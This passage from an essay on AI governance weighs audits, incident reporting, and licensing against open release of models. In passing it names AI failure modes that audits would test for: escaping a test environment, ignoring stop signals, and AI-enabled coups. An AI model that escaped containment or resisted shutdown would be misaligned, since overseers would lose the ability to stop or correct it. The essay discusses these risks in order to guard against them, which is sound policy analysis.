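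They also argue from history that experts have more influence when they cooperate. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to a treaty in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, became known for a public quarrel in 2003 and missed a chance to encourage responsible development. A few chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and the missile scientists had the advantage of wanting the same treaty.

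Stix and Maas propose four areas for agreement on AI:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse.
- International rules on military AI.
- Protection of public debate against disinformation.
- Limits on opaque systems that monitor people or shape their behaviour.

People concerned with the present might vote for a law limiting opaque systems because they worry about surveillance by companies, while longtermists might vote for the same law because they fear that one generation could lock in its values.

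Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in such an agreement. It is brittle, because allies who never discussed their reasons may not foresee when they will disagree. It is a stopgap, and adopting it too early could end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be so vague that it changes nothing, as when everyone endorses "responsible AI". They therefore recommend agreeing on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

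In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher distinguished the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk, meaning who gains when people talk about it. The *Nature* editorial combined the two by treating the benefit to technology companies as a reason to dismiss the danger. Price calls this kind of dismissal "little short of reckless", because the possible harm is so great that the bar for taking the danger seriously should be very low. But the politics is still a fair subject, since a company may describe a real danger and then propose a remedy that mainly harms its competitors.

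### Policies that serve both concerns

Independent audits would help with both kinds of harm. The *Gender Shades* audits show that outside testing can lead companies to correct errors that hurt particular groups. Outside testers can also check whether a model escapes from its test environment or keeps working after a stop signal. In both cases, auditors need access to the system, protection from retaliation and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

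The two sides need different tests, though. An auditor who measures discrimination needs data on how a system treats different groups of people, while one who tests containment needs skilled hackers. A law that required "an independent audit" without saying what the auditor must test could satisfy only one side. Under the White House accord of 2026, for instance, an auditor could confirm that a company's models don't break into other systems without checking whether they reject qualified women for jobs. An agreement to support audits will last only if it names both sets of tests.

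Compulsory incident reporting has the same strength and weakness. Victims would learn from reports that they had been harmed, and other developers would learn about a failure before they repeated it. Australia's planned rules, for example, would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour.

Robodebt involved no intrusion, and its software did what its designers intended. A reporting law that covered only intrusions and misalignment would therefore have missed a scheme that harmed hundreds of thousands of Australians. Adding serious wrongful decisions to the definition of an incident would fix this without weakening the law as a warning system for loss of control.

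### Restriction and open release

The concerns conflict most clearly over who may possess the most powerful models. A government could restrict them to a few licensed developers, or it could allow developers to publish them for anyone to download. The main effects run in opposite directions:

| Effect | A few licensed developers | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | The developer can shut it down everywhere | Nobody can recall the copies |
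| Misuse by the public | Developers can monitor users and refuse requests | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Finding hidden faults | Outsiders depend on the developer for access | Anyone with the skill can look |
| Power over others | A few companies and their governments gain it | More people and countries share it |

OpenAI could shut down the model behind the Hugging Face attack because only OpenAI was running it. If the company had published the model's weights, other people could have kept using it. Anyone who thinks that controlling very capable AI depends on being able to shut it down has a strong reason to oppose open release.

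But licensing benefits whoever holds the licences. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a university or start-up, so rules written to prevent catastrophe may also protect incumbents from competition. Mueller's fear that people will use AGI to justify centralised control is reasonable here, even if he is wrong about the danger. A small group of licence holders would also be better placed to attempt the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

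People who care about the present are split over this policy, and so are people who care about the future. Someone who campaigns against faked sexual images may want restrictions because people use downloadable models to make them. Another campaigner for present-day justice may want open models so that a few American companies don't decide how everyone else uses AI. Longtermists' views depend on whether they are more afraid of an uncontrollable machine or a permanent dictator. Stix and Maas hoped both communities could support norms for publishing risky research, but these disagreements make such norms difficult to agree on even within each community.

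Some intermediate arrangements reduce the conflict. Developers could give independent researchers deep access to a model without letting them copy it, which would make hidden faults easier to find while leaving the developer able to shut the model down. Regulators could license several developers with different owners and require them to publish older models once testing had shown that they posed little danger. None of this would give the public as much power as full release. Licensing also requires a regulator that can refuse a licence to a powerful company, and withdraw one from a company that its own government wants to protect.
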